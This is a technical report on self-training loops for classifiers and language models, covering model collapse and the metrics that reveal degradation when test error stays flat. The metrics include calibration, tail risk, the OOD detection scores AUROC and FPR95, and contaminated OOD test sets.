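# Metrics that reveal hidden degradation in iteratively self-trained models when test error stays flat

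## What a self-training loop is and what its test error leaves out

Self-training means training a machine-learning model on data that the model itself has labelled or generated. It is among the oldest approaches to semi-supervised learning, where developers have a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Developers now also use it to fine-tune language models on their own answers. In a self-training loop, the model labels or generates data, the developer trains it on those data, and the resulting model repeats the process. Each pass through the loop is a round, and round 0 is the model before any self-training.

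Developers usually judge a self-training loop by its test error, the share of wrong answers on held-out data from the same distribution as the original training data. A flat test error is harder to act on than a clear rise or fall, because a model can keep the same test error and still lose something its users want, such as reliable confidence estimates, accuracy on unusual inputs, or a usable warning when an input is unlike anything in training. Hidden degradation is a decline in any such property between rounds while test error stays within its noise.

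### One round for a classifier

*Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard form of a self-training loop. The developer trains a classifier on a small labelled set, then uses it to predict a class for each input in a large unlabelled pool. Predictions whose scores pass a threshold become pseudo-labels, which are labels that the model assigned and that training treats as correct. Those inputs move from the pool to the training set, and the developer trains a new classifier on the true labels and pseudo-labels together. The loop repeats until the pool is empty or no remaining prediction passes the threshold.

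The new classifier minimises

average loss on true labels + γ × average loss on pseudo-labels + a penalty on model size,

where the loss is usually cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label) and γ sets how much the pseudo-labels count. Nothing in the middle term distinguishes a right pseudo-label from a wrong one.

The filter is needed because if the first classifier labelled the whole pool at once, training on the result would only reproduce that classifier. Labelling part of the pool at a time lets each new model differ from the last, but the developer has to choose a confidence threshold. A low threshold admits many wrong labels, while a very high one relies heavily on a confidence measure that a small labelled set may have biased. The best value can also change from round to round. Some methods avoid a fixed threshold by taking a set proportion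 of the most confident predictions and raising that proportion as the loop goes on.

Every such rule selects labels by the classifier's confidence, whether or not they are correct. A confident mistake therefore enters the training set and trains the next classifier to repeat it, which Amini and colleagues describe as a snowball effect. The rules also favour inputs far from the boundary between classes, so early rounds add mostly easy, typical cases.

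### One round for a language model

For a language model, the pseudo-label is a whole answer, and the loop can be very simple. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, answer a fixed set of 3,000 trivia questions once each, in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). They fine-tuned the model for two passes over its own 3,000 answers, then had the new model answer the same questions again. They ran five rounds without filtering the answers and tested every version on 600 separate multiple-choice questions.

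Other loops filter the answers. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, compared two common filters over three rounds of 256 problems each, using the larger Qwen3-8B. One keeps an answer only if it matches the known solution, so it needs ground truth. The other samples eight answers to each problem and keeps those that agree with the majority. It needs no ground truth, but it discards a correct answer whenever most of the samples are wrong. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, fit such methods into a general scheme of acquiring data, selecting it, optimising the model and refining answers at the time of use, with automated evaluation guiding the cycle.

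Sumit and colleagues show that training a model on its own answers does not necessarily make it more confident in them. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to answer y. If the answers are exact samples from p, the expected training gradient is the sum over all answers of p(y) × ∇log p(y). This equals the sum of ∇p(y), which is the gradient of the total probability. The total is always 1, so the gradient is zero. Random noise still moves the model, but on average in no particular direction.

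Their standard loop broke the condition in two ways. First, it used top-p sampling, which samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens that holds 95% of the probability. When a single token already had 95%, the sampler could only pick that token, which happened at 73% of steps in round 0 and 90% in round 5. Second, the loop trained on each sampled answer twice, which pulls the model towards that answer and away from its full spread of answers. The model's entropy per token, a measure of how spread out its predictions are, fell by 60% over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats. With full sampling and a single pass, entropy was 0.292 at the start and 0.296 after four rounds, though the researchers ran that version with only one random seed. The drift therefore seems to come more from ordinary engineering choices than from self-training itself. Using a filter is another such choice,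 since its purpose is to make the training answers differ from the model's own distribution.

### What happens to the old data

Loops also differ in what they do with earlier data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, write the general case as a mixture. Each new training set comes from

α × output of the newest model + β × data of the previous round + γ × original data,

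with the three weights adding up to 1. Under replacement α is 1 and everything older disappears. Under accumulation each round's output joins all the earlier data, so the set grows and the original data remain as a shrinking share of it. Under mixing the developer holds γ above zero, either by reusing the same real data or by collecting fresh real data each time. The classic pseudo-label loop accumulates and keeps its true labels. The question-answering loop of Sumit and colleagues replaces its data every round while carrying the model's weights forward.

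Whether generated data replaces the old data or is added to it has a large effect. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of small language models on short children's stories, starting from new weights each round. Loss on held-out original stories rose from round to round when generated stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones. The larger training set does not explain the difference, because loss still rose, though more slowly, when a purely synthetic set grew at the same rate. For linear models, they proved that accumulation keeps the error below a fixed bound no matter how many rounds follow, whereas earlier work had shown that error grows steadily under replacement. Accumulation worked less well for their image models, where loss rose slowly and the generated faces kept major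 features but lost details such as glasses.

How much real data a loop needs is less settled. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters and found only minor degradation when each round kept a random 10% of the original data. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found that a fixed set of real images only delayed the decline, while enough fresh real data in every round prevented it. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that loops need more real data than earlier work had implied. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyzes image-type generators trained with some fresh real samples each round, and finds that a single one of the four sources of error in such models is enough to cause progressive drift. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026)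 lists proofs that mixing in clean data mitigates collapse for model classes from linear regression to softmax classifiers.

Part of this disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. In Alemohammad and colleagues' work, one image generator's distance from real images doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. That counts as collapse if the term covers any worsening, but not if it requires worsening without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues also object that full replacement is a poor model of how companies train on web data, where real text stays in the collection. This objection is weaker for a deliberate self-training loop, where the developer decides what to keep and some developers do replace everything.

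Accumulation can fail at variable selection even where it works well for the final model. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied pipelines that first rank thousands of variables by their association with the label and keep only the top few. With recursive pseudo-labels the ranking drifts, and the pipeline can discard a relevant variable before the final fit. Refitting on the remaining variables cannot recover it. Accumulation avoids this problem only if the pooled labels still rank the relevant variables above the rest and the sample is large enough to detect this. More data cannot correct the ranking once it has reversed.

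### Test error, and four ways it stays flat

Many studies of collapse track average loss on real data, which depends on the probabilities a model assigns. Test error is cruder, since it is only the fraction of n held-out items that the model gets wrong. If the true error rate is e, the standard error of that fraction is √(e(1 − e)/n), so a model with 5% error on 2,000 items has a standard error of about half a percentage point. If successive rounds have test errors of 5.0% and 5.4%, it is hard to tell from those figures alone whether the true error rate changed.

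The held-out items are in-distribution (ID), meaning they come from the distribution the model was trained for. Inputs from anywhere else are out-of-distribution (OOD). For a road sign classifier, a new photograph of a stop sign is ID and a photograph of a shop front is OOD. Many systems compute an OOD detection score for each input, which is meant to be larger for OOD inputs, so that they can refuse high-scoring inputs or pass them to a person.

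The usual summary of such a score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two OOD inputs, the positives, score 0.9 and 0.4, and three ID inputs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The OOD input at 0.9 ranks above all three ID inputs, and the one at 0.4 ranks above two of them. Five of the six OOD-ID pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order matters, so halving every score would not change the AUROC. The AUROC can also measure how well a model's confidence ranks its right answers above its wrong ones.

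With these terms in place, there are four reasons why test error can stay flat while a model gets worse.

Gains and losses cancel in an average. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, separates the items that go from wrong to right (corrections) from those that go from right to wrong (corruptions). The change in the number of right answers equals corrections minus corruptions, so it does not reveal either count. In one published test, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after trying to correct itself. Reitich points out that this fits anything from no corrections and 8 corruptions to 9 corrections and 17 corruptions. Had the score stayed at 191, there could have been anywhere from 0 to 9 corrections and an equal number of corruptions.

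Test error also doesn't measure confidence. The model's top choice counts as right or wrong whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. In Sumit and colleagues' self-training loop, accuracy fell only from 0.573 to 0.567 over five rounds. The model started out calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched how often it was right, but by the end its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about five percentage points.

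Test error barely reflects performance on rare inputs. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish population risk, the expected loss over all real data, from tail risk, the expected loss on improbable data, and note that tail risk can grow while population risk is stable. If a rare group makes up 1% of a test set and accuracy on that group falls from 80% to 40%, overall test error rises by 0.4 percentage points, less than one standard error in the 2,000-item example above. Rare cases are at particular risk in self-training because filters keep typical inputs more often and, in generative models, rare content tends to disappear first.

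Finally, an ID test set contains no OOD inputs, so a model could begin to give shop fronts confident road-sign labels without any change in its test error. A larger test set reduces noise and includes more rare cases, but it would not detect this failure because it samples the same distribution.

### Underspecification

These reasons hold because training can produce many different models with the same test error. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. One of their examples is an epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average duration of infection D. Early case counts grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so they determine that difference but not β and D individually. Parameter pairs that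 fit the early data equally well can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

To look for the same thing in deep learning, D'Amour and colleagues trained several copies of a model, checked that they performed about equally on held-out data, and then gave them stress tests. A stress test evaluates behaviour that ordinary held-out data do not probe. It may measure accuracy within subgroups or on a deliberately changed distribution, or compare a model's outputs on altered versions of one input.

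In their main vision experiment, they trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers that differed only in random seed. On ordinary ImageNet test images, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The effect depended on the type of corruption, and for changes in brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor guide to accuracy on the corrupted ones, and every correlation they report for these tests had a confidence interval that included zero. Choosing the classifier with the best test score would therefore not have reliably found a robust one. Any two classifiers also disagreed on an average of 16% of the ordinary images, despite their almost identical accuracy.

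Confidence varied in a similar way. D'Amour and colleagues show two classifiers, from a set of ten that identify eye disease in retinal photographs, with nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data. Their calibration differed markedly on a fifth camera type that was absent from training.

These experiments involved no self-training, and the spread they found is variation among models with equivalent test error, not decline. They show that a self-training loop can change a model's other behavior while test error stays flat, because each round is another training run that could produce any of many such models. But if a model loses two points on pixelated images between rounds, a change of seed could have caused the same drop. Evidence of degradation has to exceed that ordinary variation or show a consistent trend over several rounds and seeds.

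### A worked example

A small example that can be calculated exactly shows how a loop can damage a model without changing its test error. Each input is a single number x, and two classes are equally common. Real members of class A follow a normal distribution with mean +2 and standard deviation 1, and those of class B follow one with mean −2 and the same standard deviation. The model consists of two normal curves, one for each class, which are correct at round 0. It assigns each input to the class whose curve is higher at x.

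In each round, the model generates labelled samples with its standard deviation multiplied by 0.95, and the developer refits the curves to an unlimited number of them. This narrowing represents any practice that favours typical outputs, such as top-p sampling. Alemohammad and colleagues also model biased sampling by multiplying the variance by a factor λ of at most 1. Here λ is 0.95², or 0.9025.

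With unlimited samples, the refit recovers the narrowed curves exactly. The means stay at +2 and −2, and after five rounds the standard deviation σ is 0.95⁵, or 0.774. Since the two curves remain equally wide, they still cross at 0, and every real input gets the same answer in round 5 as in round 0. The test error stays at 2.28%, the probability that a real input lies more than two true standard deviations from its mean in the direction of 0.

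The model's confidence that an input at point x belongs to class A is 1/(1 + exp(−4x/σ²)). At x = 0.5 this is 88% in round 0, which matches the true share of real inputs at that point that belong to class A. After five rounds its confidence is 97%, but the true share is still 88%.

The tails lose probability much faster. Within one class, 0.27% of real inputs lie more than three true standard deviations from the mean. After five rounds, the model assigns that region a probability of 0.0106%, about 1/25 of the true value.

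Suppose the developer adds a detector for class A that rejects inputs too far from the class mean, and sets the cut-off so that it rejects 5% of the model's own samples of the class. In round 0 the cut-off is 1.96 from the mean, and the detector also rejects 5% of real members. In round 5 the cut-off has fallen to 1.96 × 0.774, or 1.52, and the detector rejects about 13% of real members.

| Round | Model's standard deviation | Test error | Stated confidence at x = 0.5 | Model's probability beyond 3 true standard deviations | Real members rejected |
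|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 2.28% | 88.1% | 0.270% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 0.950 | 2.28% | 90.2% | 0.159% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 0.857 | 2.28% | 93.8% | 0.047% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 0.774 | 2.28% | 96.6% | 0.011% | 12.9% |

The test error column is perfectly flat only with unlimited samples. Alemohammad and colleagues prove that with finite samples, the spread of a fitted normal distribution shrinks to zero even without biased sampling, while its mean wanders at random. In a two-class loop, wandering means would shift the boundary and eventually change the test error. More biased sampling makes the spread vanish sooner, which stops the wandering earlier, so a loop with heavily biased sampling can look more stable by its test error than one without.

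Tracking OOD detection instead of test error would not reveal the degradation in this example if the score is the distance to the nearest class mean and the summary is AUROC. The means have not moved, so every input keeps its score from round 0, and the AUROC stays the same for any set of OOD inputs. Dividing each distance by the model's standard deviation would change the scores but not their order, so the AUROC would still not change. AUROC does not reflect the extra false alarms because they come from a cut-off that has moved, and AUROC does not depend on any cut-off.

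## How out-of-distribution detection is scored

An OOD detector computes a score for each input from the outputs or internal features of a classifier that is no longer being trained, and rejects inputs that score above a cut-off. In the example of the two normal curves, only the cut-off moved. In a neural network, self-training can also change the scores, and how they change depends on the formula used to compute them.

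### Four scores

A neural classifier turns an input x into features z, a list of numbers from its next-to-last layer. It uses z to compute one number for each class c, the logit f_c, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_j exp(f_j).

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline:

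MSP(x) = the largest p_c.

A low maximum softmax probability (MSP) suggests an OOD input, so the detection score is −MSP. MSP can be badly wrong as a measure of confidence and still detect OOD inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The AUROC was still 0.90 because real digits usually received even higher confidence.

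Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the energy instead, which tends to be higher for OOD inputs:

E(x) = −log(exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_C)).

The two scores are related by log MSP = E + the largest logit. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the MSP unchanged but lowers the energy by 5, so energy keeps information about the overall level of the logits that MSP discards. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the classifier was for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary photograph and a picture of a house number had similar MSPs (1.00 and 0.99) but different energies (−11.19 and −7.11).

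Both scores change if self-training makes the logits larger. Here is one input before and after all its logits double:

| Logits | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | −2.41 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | −4.14 |

Doubling the logits doesn't change the predicted class, so test error stays the same, but the input looks more familiar by either score. Doubling can also change which of two inputs has the higher maximum softmax probability (MSP). An input with logits of 5, 4 and 0 has an MSP of 73%, and one with logits of 3, 1.5 and 1.5 has an MSP of 69%. After doubling, their MSPs are 88% and 91%. This reversal cannot happen with only two classes, because the MSP then depends only on the gap between the two logits.

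The other two scores measure distances between features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which describes how features spread around their class means. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

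M(x) = the smallest (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

A given distance counts for more in a direction where the training features vary little. The formula assumes that each class forms a roughly normal cloud, and Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that real features fail a test of this assumption. Their alternative scales every feature vector to length 1 and takes the distance to the k-th nearest training example:

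D_k(x) = ‖z/‖z‖ − z_(k)‖.

They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes.

### FPR95 and the choice of positive class

AUROC summarises the ranking over all possible cut-offs. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the single cut-off that gives a true positive rate of 95%. Suppose a detector scores 20 ID and 20 OOD inputs as follows.

| Score | ID inputs | OOD inputs |
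|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

If OOD is the positive class, the detector must flag 19 of the 20 OOD inputs, so it flags every input that scores 0.3 or above. That includes 10 of the 20 ID inputs, so FPR95 is 50%. If ID is the positive class, the detector must accept 19 of the 20 ID inputs, so it accepts every input that scores 0.5 or below. That includes 4 of the 20 OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 20%.

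Papers commonly treat either ID or OOD inputs as the positive class. Liu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues treat ID as positive. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, and *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) treat OOD as positive. The Python library `detectors` labels ID inputs as positive, while `pytorch-ood` labels OOD inputs as positive (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*). A developer who switches libraries between rounds could therefore see a large change in FPR95 even though the model hasn't changed. From here on, this report treats OOD as the positive class and notes any FPR95 that follows the other convention.

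AUROC avoids this problem. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score gives the same probability, and in the table it is 0.92 either way. The area under the precision-recall curve, another common summary, depends on which class is treated as positive and on how many inputs of each kind the test contains.

### When the ranking and the cut-off disagree

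A deployed detector has a fixed cut-off. Sun and colleagues set it using only ID data, so that the detector accepts a high share of ID inputs, typically 95%. In the table, this gives a cut-off of 0.7, which flags 1 of 20 ID inputs and 16 of 20 OOD inputs.

Now suppose a round of self-training multiplies every score by 0.8. The order is the same, so AUROC remains 0.92. FPR95 doesn't change either, because computing it means choosing a new cut-off for each model. But the old cut-off of 0.7 now catches only the 12 OOD inputs that used to score 0.9, so the share of OOD inputs caught drops from 80% to 60%. To detect this failure, a developer has to count catches and false alarms at the round-0 cut-off.

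The reverse can also happen. If the ten ID inputs at 0.1 move up to 0.5, the detector with its cut-off at 0.7 behaves as before, but AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.84 and FPR95 rises from 50% to 100%. Whether this counts as degradation depends on whether anyone would want to use a lower cut-off.

On real data, too, AUROC can worsen while FPR95 improves. When Liu and colleagues replaced the MSP score with the energy score on the same CIFAR-10 classifier and tested on images of textures, FPR95 (with ID as positive) improved from 59.3% to 52.8%, while AUROC worsened from 0.885 to 0.852.

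### How self-training can move the scores

Training with cross-entropy raises the label's logit relative to the others, and Liu and colleagues show that it tends to lower the energy of the training inputs. Pseudo-labels have the same effect as true labels. If an OOD input passes the confidence filter, the next round of training should make that input, and perhaps similar ones, look more in-distribution.

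Sharper logits need not affect the distance scores. If only the final layer's weights grow, the features don't change, so M and D_k don't either. If the feature vectors double in length, D_k still doesn't change because it rescales them. M doesn't change either if the developer refits the means and covariance, but with the round-0 values, ordinary inputs could look far from every class. If detection gets worse with MSP or energy but not with the distance scores, this therefore suggests a change in the final layer more than a loss of information from the features.

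Wrong pseudo-labels affect the Mahalanobis score more directly, since its means and covariance come from labelled training data. For example, a single feature might have two equally large classes, centred at 0 and 10 with variance 1. An OOD input at 5 then has a squared distance of 25 from either class, far above the cut-off of 3.84 that rejects 5% of ID inputs. If the loop swaps the labels of 10% of each class, the estimated means become 1 and 9 and the estimated variance becomes 10. The input's squared distance falls to 16/10, or 1.6, so the old cut-off no longer rejects it. Most ID inputs still have smaller distances than the OOD input, so AUROC would fall much less than the catch rate.

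This calculation holds the features fixed, whereas real training would change them. Lee and colleagues also report that their score is relatively robust when some training labels are random. This is only partly reassuring for self-training, because its errors cluster on inputs that the model confuses rather than occurring at random. A simple check is to leave the labels out. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a version without separate classes detects OOD inputs about as well as the original. D_k doesn't use labels either, but an OOD input that enters the stored training set will make its neighbours look familiar.

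Another danger is that the network stops representing what makes an OOD input unusual. Yang and colleagues call this domain-sensitivity collapse, and consider it for training data from a single domain, such as microscope images of tissue. These images all look like microscope slides, so their shared look does not help distinguish tissue types. Representing it does little to reduce the cross-entropy loss, and regularisation, which penalises unneeded complexity, favours dropping it. The features shrink towards a small subspace that separates the classes. An image from another domain may differ from the training data mainly in directions that the network suppresses.

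Yang and colleagues prove bounds on the gap between ID and OOD scores in such a case. If OOD features resemble ID features inside the class subspace, and both have only small components outside it, their nearest-neighbour distances are similar. MSP and energy have the same weakness because the final layer barely responds to the suppressed directions. Mahalanobis distance gives extra weight to directions with little variance, but practical versions limit that weight to keep the calculation stable. The researchers present the bounds to explain why scores fail and do not claim that the bounds are tight.

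Their colon tissue experiment shows that accuracy is a poor measure of this. A ResNet-50 trained on six tissue types reached 99.7% accuracy, but its 2,048 features varied in the equivalent of only about five dimensions. On images from other domains, its FPR95 with energy was 70.7%. The researchers then trained the network to also predict the class-independent part of the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. Accuracy was again 99.7%, but FPR95 fell to 25.8%, with a spread of 23 points over five splits of the data. Averaged over eight datasets, the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score fell from 25.6% to 13.9%.

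Results vary between individual datasets. For clothing images, the additional task raised the energy score's FPR95 from 15.8% to 53.7% but lowered the Mahalanobis score's from 6.3% to 2.7%. Rock photographs, whose features had hardly collapsed, started with a Mahalanobis FPR95 of 46.5%, compared with 12.7% for colon tissue, so collapse is not the only factor that affects detection.

All these networks had ordinary supervised training on true labels, so the link to self-training is an inference. It is plausible because training on pseudo-labels does no more than training on true labels to preserve features that don't separate the classes, and each round adds more training. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned DINOv2 itself on single-domain data. Although the model started with rich features, the effective number of feature dimensions fell during training and FPR95 tended to rise.

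### Near, far and contaminated test sets

An AUROC for OOD detection is always measured against a particular set of OOD inputs. *OpenOOD* (2022) distinguishes near-OOD sets, which contain new classes in a similar style, from far-OOD sets, which also differ obviously in style. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which show other everyday objects, and their far-OOD sets contain digits, textures and scenes.

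This division by meaning is harder with the 1,000 varied classes of ImageNet-1K. There Zhang and colleagues group the OOD sets by how well existing detectors perform on them, so worse scores on near-OOD sets are to be expected. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) sort OOD sets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the training data in the feature space of CLIP, a separate model of images and text. House numbers are mid for CIFAR-10 but far for Tiny ImageNet, so the label depends on both datasets. They also find that the best type of score changes with the distance of the OOD data and the geometry of the features. If self-training alters that geometry, one score can deteriorate while another still works.

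A score that detects far-OOD images well may detect near-OOD images poorly. When Yang and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis score to DINOv2 without fine-tuning, FPR95 averaged 1.1% for images from other domains but 81.2% for unfamiliar classes from the same domain. Results can also vary widely between far-OOD sets. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, Sun and colleagues measured a Mahalanobis FPR95 (with ID as positive) of 6% on iSUN and 84% on Places365, both collections of scenes.

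Some OOD test sets contain many images that are not OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the sets commonly used with ImageNet-1K. They found objects from ImageNet classes in 59.5% of the images in Places, 57.0% in Species and 53.4% in SSB-easy. The share was 41.6% in SSB-hard, one of the two near-OOD sets that Zhang and colleagues use for ImageNet. Sometimes a whole category overlaps, as with "hayfield" and the ImageNet class "hay". In other cases, the picture happens to include an object from an ImageNet class, such as a plate beside a table knife.

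Contamination limits the AUROC a detector can reach. If a detector ranked every truly OOD image in Places above every ID image, and the contaminated images scored like other ID images, its AUROC would be 0.405 + 0.595/2, or about 0.70. Contamination also penalises better models. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole at the side. A strong classifier recognised the pole, which is an ImageNet class, and the evaluation counted its confidence as a mistake. A weaker classifier missed the pole and had low confidence, which the evaluation counted as a correct OOD detection. In a self-training loop, a round that improved recognition of background objects could therefore lower the measured OOD detection score, while damage to that recognition could raise it.

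Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner set, NINCO, by checking each of its 5,879 images by hand. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger manually curated set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. Even a clean set can become unsuitable if the self-training loop's unlabelled pool contains the same classes, because the model may have trained on images of those classes with in-distribution pseudo-labels.

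### Detection and accuracy under shift

OOD detection means rejecting inputs that belong to none of the model's classes, such as a photograph of a car given to an animal classifier. A blurry photograph of a dog is also unlike the training images, but "dog" is still the right answer, so the model is scored on accuracy. Researchers often call this second case OOD generalisation, which makes the two easy to confuse.

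Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photo of a dog as in-distribution (ID) if the model knows the class "dog". Their "full-spectrum" test adds such images to the ID side, so a detector that rejects them raises a false alarm. They found this test much harder for all current methods than the standard one. If blurry dogs counted as out-of-distribution (OOD) instead, a model would score better for losing confidence in them, even if it had become worse at recognising dogs.

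Detection and accuracy under shift can move in opposite directions. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite experiments by Harun and colleagues in which contracting each class's features more strongly helped OOD detection but hurt generalisation. This seems to conflict with domain-sensitivity collapse, where contraction harms detection. One possible explanation is that tighter classes leave more empty space between them, which helps if OOD features fall into that space. It doesn't help if the network has discarded the differences between OOD and training inputs and places OOD inputs inside the classes, as Yang and colleagues assume in their proofs.

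## What out-of-distribution detection shows about models trained on imperfect or self-made labels

The networks in which features collapsed had all trained on true labels, so they are only indirect evidence that self-training harms OOD detection. An older experiment on image classifiers, in Augustin and Hein's *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020), tested this directly by measuring test error and OOD detection after every round of self-training. In some of the self-training loops, detection became much worse while test error hardly changed.

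### Test error and detection, round by round

Augustin and Hein used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as labelled data and 80 Million Tiny Images as the unlabelled pool. The pool's creators collected it by searching the web for more than 53,000 nouns, and have since withdrawn it because it includes offensive images. It contains pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but about 100 times as many pictures of other things. This makes the loop "open-world", unlike a closed-world loop, where every unlabelled image belongs to a known class.

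For CIFAR-10, the loop kept up to 25,000 of the most confident pseudo-labels per class in round 1, 50,000 in round 2 and 75,000 in round 3. Each image also had to pass a confidence threshold, set so that at least 99.8% of the validation images above it belonged to the class. The researchers retrained the classifier, a ResNet-50, from scratch in each round. The detection score was the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and the AUROC is averaged over five OOD sets, including house numbers, flowers and food.

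The researchers compared this standard loop with two variants. One added a second threshold, which only 0.2% of images from a known OOD set could pass. The other, which they call out-distribution aware, used both thresholds and also trained the classifier to have low confidence on the unlabelled images it did not select. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Loop | Measure | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
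|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Test error | 3.89% | 3.14% | 3.20% | 3.54% |
| Standard | AUROC | 0.927 | 0.894 | 0.837 | 0.759 |
| With OOD threshold | Test error | 3.89% | 3.18% | 3.04% | 3.07% |
| With OOD threshold | AUROC | 0.927 | 0.904 | 0.841 | 0.857 |
| Out-distribution aware | Test error | 3.19% | 2.15% | 2.01% | 1.88% |
| Out-distribution aware | AUROC | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.990 |

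With 10,000 test images, a test error near 3% has a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points. In the loop with the OOD threshold, test errors in rounds 1 to 3 differ by at most 0.14 points, while AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.857. In the standard loop, AUROC fell by 0.057 between rounds 1 and 2, while test error changed by 0.06 points. By round 3, test error was 0.4 points higher than in round 1, which is about 1.6 standard errors of the difference if the two figures are independent. It was still lower than in round 0, so a developer who tracked only test error would have concluded that self-training had helped.

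The result on CIFAR-100 was similar. Between rounds 1 and 2 of the standard loop, test error fell only from 17.56% to 17.54%, while AUROC fell from 0.812 to 0.767. In round 3 test error rose by less than one percentage point, to 18.40%, but Augustin and Hein judge from the selected images that the loop had broken down for most classes by then.

Those images show that the CIFAR-10 classifier had come to label people as "dog" or "horse" and flags as "plane". The CIFAR-100 classifier labelled cooked food as "crab", probably because some training pictures of crabs include plates. The number of selected images was also a warning sign. In the standard loop, 211,000 images passed the threshold for "frog" in round 1 and 1.2 million did in round 2. In the out-distribution aware loop, the number never exceeded 12,000.

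Test error probably stayed flat because every round kept the true labels. The wrong pseudo-labels were mostly on pictures of people, food and flags, and the CIFAR-10 test set has no such classes. But in the loop with the OOD threshold, error on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 16.5% in round 1 to 19.0% in round 3.

The out-distribution aware loop shows that self-training need not damage detection. Its round-0 classifier learns the true labels of the labelled images and, for every image in the pool, a uniform prediction over the K classes. Let p_in(x) be the density of the labelled distribution at input x, p_all(x) the density of the pool, and p_in(k|x) the true probability of class k. Augustin and Hein prove that the best prediction is then

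(p_in(k|x) × p_in(x) + p_all(x)/K) / (p_in(x) + p_all(x)).

Suppose there are ten classes and the true probability of "frog" is 0.9. Where the labelled data are nine times as dense as the pool, the classifier should give "frog" a probability of 0.82. Where the pool is 99 times as dense as the labelled data, it should give about 0.11. The classes rank in the same order in both places, so the classifier loses no accuracy by being less confident about unfamiliar inputs. In later rounds, the training target for each unselected image is the average of the uniform prediction and the classifier's own. When the researchers used the classifier's own predictions without this averaging, AUROC fell from 0.991 in round 1 to 0.984 in round 3.

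Sometimes the test error alone would have been enough reason to stop the loop. The researchers fine-tuned PyramidNet-272, a larger network, in each round instead of retraining it from scratch. The standard loop raised its test error on CIFAR-10 from 1.5% to 2.6% as AUROC fell from 0.954 to 0.871.

Augustin and Hein report one value per round, with no spread over random seeds. However, AUROC fell in every round of the standard loop for both datasets and both networks, twelve times in all, which is hard to attribute to noise. They used only a confidence score, so their results cannot show whether AUROC fell because the outputs became sharper or because the features lost information. For CIFAR-10, the two variants with an OOD threshold used CIFAR-100 images both to set that threshold and as one of the five OOD test sets, which may have inflated their AUROC.

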